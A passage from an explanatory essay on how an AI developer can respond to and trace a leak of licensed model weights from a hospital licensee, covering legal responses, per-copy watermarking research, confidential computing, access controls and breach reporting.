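| Asking C to preserve evidence | C's records may help to explain the leak | Yes |
| Suspending new deliveries | Another copy might escape in the same way | Yes, for a short time |
| Claiming damages under the licence | Whatever the licence makes C pay for | Nearly, under a strict rule, but otherwise no |
| Publicly accusing C of leaking the model | C's managers released it | No |
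| Bringing criminal charges against a person | That person committed a particular crime | No |

**Preserving evidence.** The developer should make this request as soon as it has a match, because logs expire and the request doesn't accuse anyone. It would make the same request whether it suspected a manager, an employee or a thief. If C refuses, the developer can ask a court for an order, and the match is a good reason to ask for one.

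**Suspending deliveries.** A short suspension makes sense under most explanations of the leak, because a dishonest employee or an intruder still in the network could also take the next version. But a suspension based on suspicion could last too long and harm C. Rules for blocking bank cards address a similar problem. Under the Council of the EU's text, a bank may block a card if it has objective reasons to suspect fraud. It must normally tell the customer why, review the reasons within two business days and unblock or replace the card once they no longer apply.

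Two days would be too short to investigate a hospital network, but a licence could use the same structure with, for example, a review every two weeks. C could end the suspension by showing that it had moved the weights to a safer server, even if nobody had yet found the culprit. Because doctors may depend on the model C already uses, the developer should also be slower to withdraw it than to hold back a new version.

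**Contract damages.** If C promised to pay for any leak, the developer needs little more than the match and proof of its losses. If C promised reasonable care, the developer also needs evidence of how C looked after the copy, though C may have to produce that evidence under the presumption. Nobody has to name the culprit in either case. If C agreed to pay only for leaks by its managers or staff, the court has to decide whether there was an inside leak or a theft, but not necessarily which employee was responsible. If the developer claims that C leaked the model on purpose, it has to identify the culprit, because it must connect the release to people whose decisions count as C's.

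**Public naming.** "The leaked file came from C's copy" may be true, but many readers will take it to mean that C leaked the model, as they could with the headlines about Kosove's disc. If C sued for libel in England, the developer could use truth as a defence, but it would have to prove that its statement was substantially true in the sense an ordinary reader would give it. The match wouldn't be enough if the court read the statement as an accusation. In American cases about matters of public concern, the claimant usually has to prove that the statement was false.

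The developer can leave C's name out of a public warning that its model is circulating. It may have to name C in a lawsuit or a police report, but it can describe C there as the licensee whose copy leaked. If it names C publicly before the investigation ends, it should say in the same sentence that C may be the victim of a theft.

**Criminal charges.** The prosecution has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person committed the crime, and a presumption in C's licence can't make that easier, because the accused employee never agreed to it. The entry in C's log would by itself fall well short of that standard. A match can justify opening an investigation, but prosecutors could responsibly charge the administrator only with evidence that connects the person to the copying, such as the weights on a personal drive, a payment or a message arranging the sale.

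## How can a trace be made to reach further than the licensee?

Evidence against a particular person is hard to collect after a leak, because logs expire and the fingerprint identifies only C. C and the developer can make this easier by deciding, when they sign the licence, how many marked copies C gets, who can open them and where the records are kept.

### A different mark for every server

Suppose C runs the model on five servers and has ten administrators. If the servers hold identical files, a match leads only to C. The developer could instead give each server its own variant, so that a match leads to a particular server.

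If the mark traces the leak to server 3 but all ten administrators can reach all five servers, all ten are still suspects, as is any intruder who got into server 3. If C lets only two administrators into each server, the same mark leaves only two staff suspects. Second-level marks are therefore much more useful to a licensee that also divides access among its staff.

A server's mark can also help distinguish a theft from an inside leak, which a mark for the whole of C can't do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only server 3 is connected to the internet. An intruder would take its copy 80% of the time, whereas an administrator would be equally likely to take any of the five copies, so would take server 3's 20% of the time. A match to server 3 is then four times as likely after a theft as after an inside leak. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the match raises the probability of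 a theft from 50% to 80%. A match to a server with no outside connection would instead make a leak by an administrator more likely.

Each variant has to stay on its assigned server. If server 3 breaks down and staff restore it from server 1's backup, a later leak from server 3 will have server 1's mark. C would need to record every such move, or ask the developer for a fresh copy each time.

Developers are unlikely to run out of marks. Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, mark models that consist of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each word. Their mark is a code of 16 digits, each from 0 to 3. For each digit, a secret phrase makes the router pick one of four experts chosen in advance, and the developer reads the digit from the router's choice. Liu and colleagues train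 64 small add-ons once, one for each value of each digit, and build each copy by merging 16 of them into the weights. That allows

$$4^{16}=4{,}294{,}967{,}296$$

different codes, and a new variant needs no further training. They identified every copy in tests with up to 10,000 licensees.

On average, the marked models kept 96.9% of the originals' accuracy on four kinds of task, but some losses were larger. One of the five models fell from 45.7% to 38.3% on a reading test, so a hospital should try a marked copy on its own work before accepting it. Longer codes did not make the models noticeably worse, so a developer that already marks each licensee's copy can also mark each server's copy with little further loss of quality.

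Other schemes also have spare capacity. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) taught a model with eight billion weights 24,576 secret question-and-answer pairs without significantly reducing its quality. Their scheme gives each copy a random selection of such pairs. In tests with 2,048 copies, about 500 pairs per copy were enough to identify at least one of three pooled copies almost every time. Zhang and colleagues embedded a 15-bit mark and read it without error in *CLMTracing*. Even a mark that short could distinguish 32,768 copies, although using more marks raises the risk of a chance match and requires a stricter threshold.

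Second-level marks make one kind of tampering easier, because an administrator who can reach all five servers can average the five variants to blur their marks. With 10,000 licensees and the 16-digit code, Liu and colleagues could still identify every copy in mixtures of up to five. A mixture of all five variants would also be a useful clue, because whoever made it needed access to all five servers.

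Marks that are harder to remove can make a model less accurate. *ZK-Trace* (Karim, Raichur and colleagues, 2026) describes a mark designed to survive even if a thief trains a new model to imitate the internal workings of the stolen one. The mark usually survived, but it lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points on satellite-navigation data and 6.1 on a standard set of pictures. Training a new model to imitate only the stolen model's answers still removed the mark.

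Karim and colleagues also acknowledge that their scheme can't tell whether a copy was leaked by its recipient or by the server that issued it, since both have the same file. If C's own IT department prepares the five variants, anyone there who keeps a copy of server 3's variant could leak it and leave server 3's administrators under suspicion.

### Marks at every handover

Suppose C passes its copy to a hosting company, which passes it to a subcontractor. *Lime* (Backes, Grimm and Kate, 2014) proposes a system for following confidential data along such a chain by adding a mark at every handover. One of its examples is a leak of personal data about up to 108,000 Florida state employees. Three companies in a chain of subcontractors had held the data, and nobody could prove which had leaked it.

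The simplest version has an obvious weakness. If C marks a copy for the hosting company and sends it over, C has that marked copy too, and could leak it and blame the hosting company. Backes and colleagues prevent this as follows:

1. The hosting company signs a statement with both parties' names and the time, and C hides the statement in the file.
2. C cuts the file into parts and makes two versions of each part, one marked 0 and the other marked 1.
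3. The hosting company picks one version of each part through oblivious transfer, a cryptographic method that hides its choices from C and the rejected versions from the hosting company.
4. The hosting company joins the parts together and keeps C's signed receipts, which prove what it picked.

The finished copy has a pattern of 0s and 1s that C doesn't know. To frame the hosting company, C would have to guess the whole pattern. With $n$ parts, the chance of guessing it is $1/2^n$, or about one in a million for 20 parts.

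After a leak, an auditor starts with the developer and works down the chain, asking each holder for the keys that reveal the next mark. This requires something of everyone:

- The developer keeps its marking keys and, for some kinds of mark, the unmarked original.
- C marks every copy it passes on and keeps the keys and signed statements.
- The hosting company signs for its copy, keeps its receipts and does the same with its own subcontractors.
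- All of them accept the auditor and answer its questions.

If C gives the hosting company an unmarked copy to save time, a leak of that copy can be traced only as far as C, so C has a good reason to follow the procedure.

The trail also stops at the last company that signed for a copy. A cloud provider that only rents out machines may never sign for one, so this system would not have led to the provider through which an intruder reached Fireworks' machines. Although marks at every handover can clear the companies higher up the chain, they can't show what happened inside the last one. Backes and colleagues mention outside attackers at the start of their paper, but their rule is that "the last consumer in the lineage is the leaker". A theft from the subcontractor would therefore make it look guilty, just as a theft from C makes C look guilty now.

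Backes and colleagues tested their system on pictures. Tracing model weights through a chain of holders would require fitting several marks in one file. In *PathMark* (2026), the rate of false matches rose from 2% with one mark to 26% with sixteen, and the practical limit was five to eight marks. That is enough for most chains of subcontractors. Zhang, Xu and Zhu put twelve marks into one model and read all of them correctly (*LineageMark*, 2026). In a shorter chain, four marks and three rounds of retraining lowered the average score on three general tests from 47.5% to 47.3%. Their largest model had 1.3 billion weights, so a leading model might behave differently. Their method also doesn't show the order in which the holders added their marks, so an auditor would still need dated, signed statements like those in *Lime*.

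### Weights that administrators can't read

An administrator can normally read any file on a server, including the model's weights. Confidential computing runs a program so that even the machine's administrators can't see inside it. The processor encrypts the program's memory with keys that the operating system never has. The processor also produces a signed measurement of the software it has loaded, called an attestation, which lets someone elsewhere check what is running.

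In a design published by the chip company NVIDIA, the developer encrypts the weights before delivering them. A separate service checks the attestation and releases the key only to approved software on genuine hardware. C's administrators can't open the weights file, and the developer doesn't see the questions C's doctors ask or the answers they get.

For large language models, the protection has to cover the graphics chips, which do most of the computation. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), NVIDIA's H100 chips encrypted data sent from the main processor but left their own memory and the links between them unprotected. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the newer Blackwell generation protects both. Encrypting the transfers slows the model down, although *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) cites measurements of nearly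 normal speed on the H100 under the right conditions.

Companies already sell models with this protection. Google Cloud offers its Gemini models for use in customers' own data centres, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the system supports confidential computing on both kinds of chip, audit logs and access controls. Customers can also get the system through the cloud company Cirrascale, even for sites with no outside connection. The AI company Cohere sells Model Vault Encrypted, a service in which the cloud operator can't read the memory of the machine that runs the model, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*. Anthropic has also worked on the idea, and published *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) with the security company Pattern Labs.

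If C used such a system, several common explanations for a leak would be much less likely. Someone who found a drive lost by a courier could not use the model on it, and neither a dishonest administrator nor an intruder with an administrator's password could simply copy the weights. Physical attacks that researchers published in 2025 weaken this protection when someone has access to the hardware.

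NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists other gaps, including flaws in the software that runs the model and a compromised administrator of the service that releases the keys. That administrator may work for the developer. If a fingerprinted copy leaked from a system like this, the developer would have to investigate its own staff as well as C's. Presuming that C was responsible would also be harder to justify, because C might not have the most important records.

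C needs suitable hardware for this, and it can no longer inspect or retrain the weights unless the developer's software allows it. C also has to trust that software with patients' records, since NVIDIA's list of gaps includes malicious software supplied by the developer. An outside expert could check the software before C installs it, and the attestation could then confirm that C is running the version the expert checked.

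### Two approvals and an outside log

A cheaper measure is to require two administrators to approve any export of the weights. Suppose each of C's ten administrators has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being willing to leak the model. The chance that at least one of them is willing is about 1%. The chance that at least two are is about

$$\binom{10}{2}\times0.001^2=0.000045,$$

or one in 22,000.

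The real chance is higher, because friends may act together, a dishonest administrator may trick a colleague into approving a routine-looking request, or an intruder may have stolen two passwords. Still, an export with two approvals gives investigators two people to question separately. If the weights left without any approval, somebody got around the rule, which points to an intruder or to one of the few people with enough control of the server to do so.

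C can also send a copy of each log entry to a machine outside its control as soon as the server records it. Nickolas Sharp could change how long his employer's systems kept their logs, but he could not have changed how long another organisation kept its copies. An administrator might still stop C's server from sending entries, but the outside log would show when the entries stopped.

An outside log is useful mainly because it rules out later tampering and accidental expiry, which makes a missing entry better evidence that nothing happened. Its entries can still be false, since an intruder may have used an administrator's password.

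An independent custodian, such as an auditing firm, would be better placed to keep this log than the developer, which has an interest in the outcome of any dispute. The custodian could store the entries encrypted and decrypt them only after a match or a reported break-in.

### Slow connections

The server that runs the model can have a slow connection to the outside world even if the rest of the hospital has a fast one. A large model may take up a terabyte, which is $8\times10^{12}$ bits. At one gigabit per second, sending it takes

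$$\frac{8\times10^{12}}{10^{9}}=8{,}000\text{ seconds},$$

or about 2.2 hours. At ten megabits per second, it takes 800,000 seconds, which is over nine days. Smaller files go faster:

| Size of file | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 14 gigabytes (Llama-2-7B) | 2 minutes | 3 hours |
| 250 gigabytes | 33 minutes | 2.3 days |
| 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |

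The limit would hardly affect C's doctors, because ten megabits per second is about a million characters of text per second. But it does little to protect a small model, and a thief can shrink a large one first. Storing each number in four bits instead of sixteen would reduce the terabyte to 250 gigabytes.

A limit can also help rule out suspects. Suppose an intruder was on the server for a week before C's staff removed them, and the leaked file is a terabyte. The intruder could not have sent all of it over the slow connection in that time. They might have moved it to another machine at C with a faster connection, so the limit has to apply to every route off the server. If it does, traffic records showing no long transfer are stronger evidence that a remote intruder didn't take the file than they would be with a fast connection.

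### Reporting a break-in early

C's claim that hackers stole the model is more convincing if C made the claim before anyone found the leaked file, because no one had yet accused C.

Reporting a break-in before the leak comes to light can help C much more than the lack of such a report hurts it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that licensees make an early report in 30% of thefts but in only 2% of inside leaks, either by coincidence or because somebody is preparing an excuse. An early report is then 15 times as likely with a theft as with an inside leak, and it raises the probability of theft from 50% to 94%. Without an early report, the probability falls only to 42%, because many victims don't know that anyone has broken in.

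The report has to concern the machines that held the weights, because a hospital that reported every suspicious email would always have a recent report on file, whoever leaked the model. An employee planning a leak could also stage a break-in and let C report it in good faith. The developer and C should therefore preserve the logs and start an examination as soon as the report arrives, rather than waiting until a copy appears online.

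A first report doesn't need to be complete. Fireworks wrongly suggested in its first notice that the intruder had not reached customers' models, but the notice still established early that a break-in had occurred. C could report what it has found and which machines it has searched so far, then correct the report later. Hospitals in the European Union are used to this kind of deadline, since they normally have 72 hours to tell a regulator about a breach of personal data.

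Licensees may not report a leak if they expect to lose the model as a result. Larson Studios lost clients after its break-in, and Innovative Artists faced a lawsuit after it handed over its download log. A licence could encourage reporting by stating that a prompt report is not an admission of fault and that the developer won't withdraw the existing model because of it.

### What will a licensee accept?

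The hospital probably wanted its own copy to keep outsiders away from its systems, so it may not want the developer to watch its servers, even indirectly. Traffic records show how heavily the hospital uses the model, and a developer could search them for unrelated breaches of the licence. The contract can reduce this worry by allowing the custodian to release only the records relevant to a leak.

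C's administrators have more to lose. A log of every login also shows when each of them starts work and who is on duty at night. C can limit the outside log to the servers that hold the weights, replace names with code numbers, and be the only one to keep the list that matches them. In some countries it may also have to consult its staff. In Germany, for example, works councils have a say in technology that can monitor employees. But the records could protect staff too, since an administrator who was not logged in to server 3 could cite them as evidence.

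Confidential computing costs more in hardware but needs less surveillance, because there is less reason to record everything people do when they can't open the file. For a small clinic with a 14-gigabyte model, either approach may cost more than a leak would. A traffic limit and a duty to report break-ins would probably be a sensible minimum for such a clinic.

Some licensees will refuse outside logs altogether. The developer could let C either accept the logs and pay for a leak only if C was careless, or keep its records private and pay for any leak, whoever caused it. In the second case, the developer has much less need to know what happened inside C.
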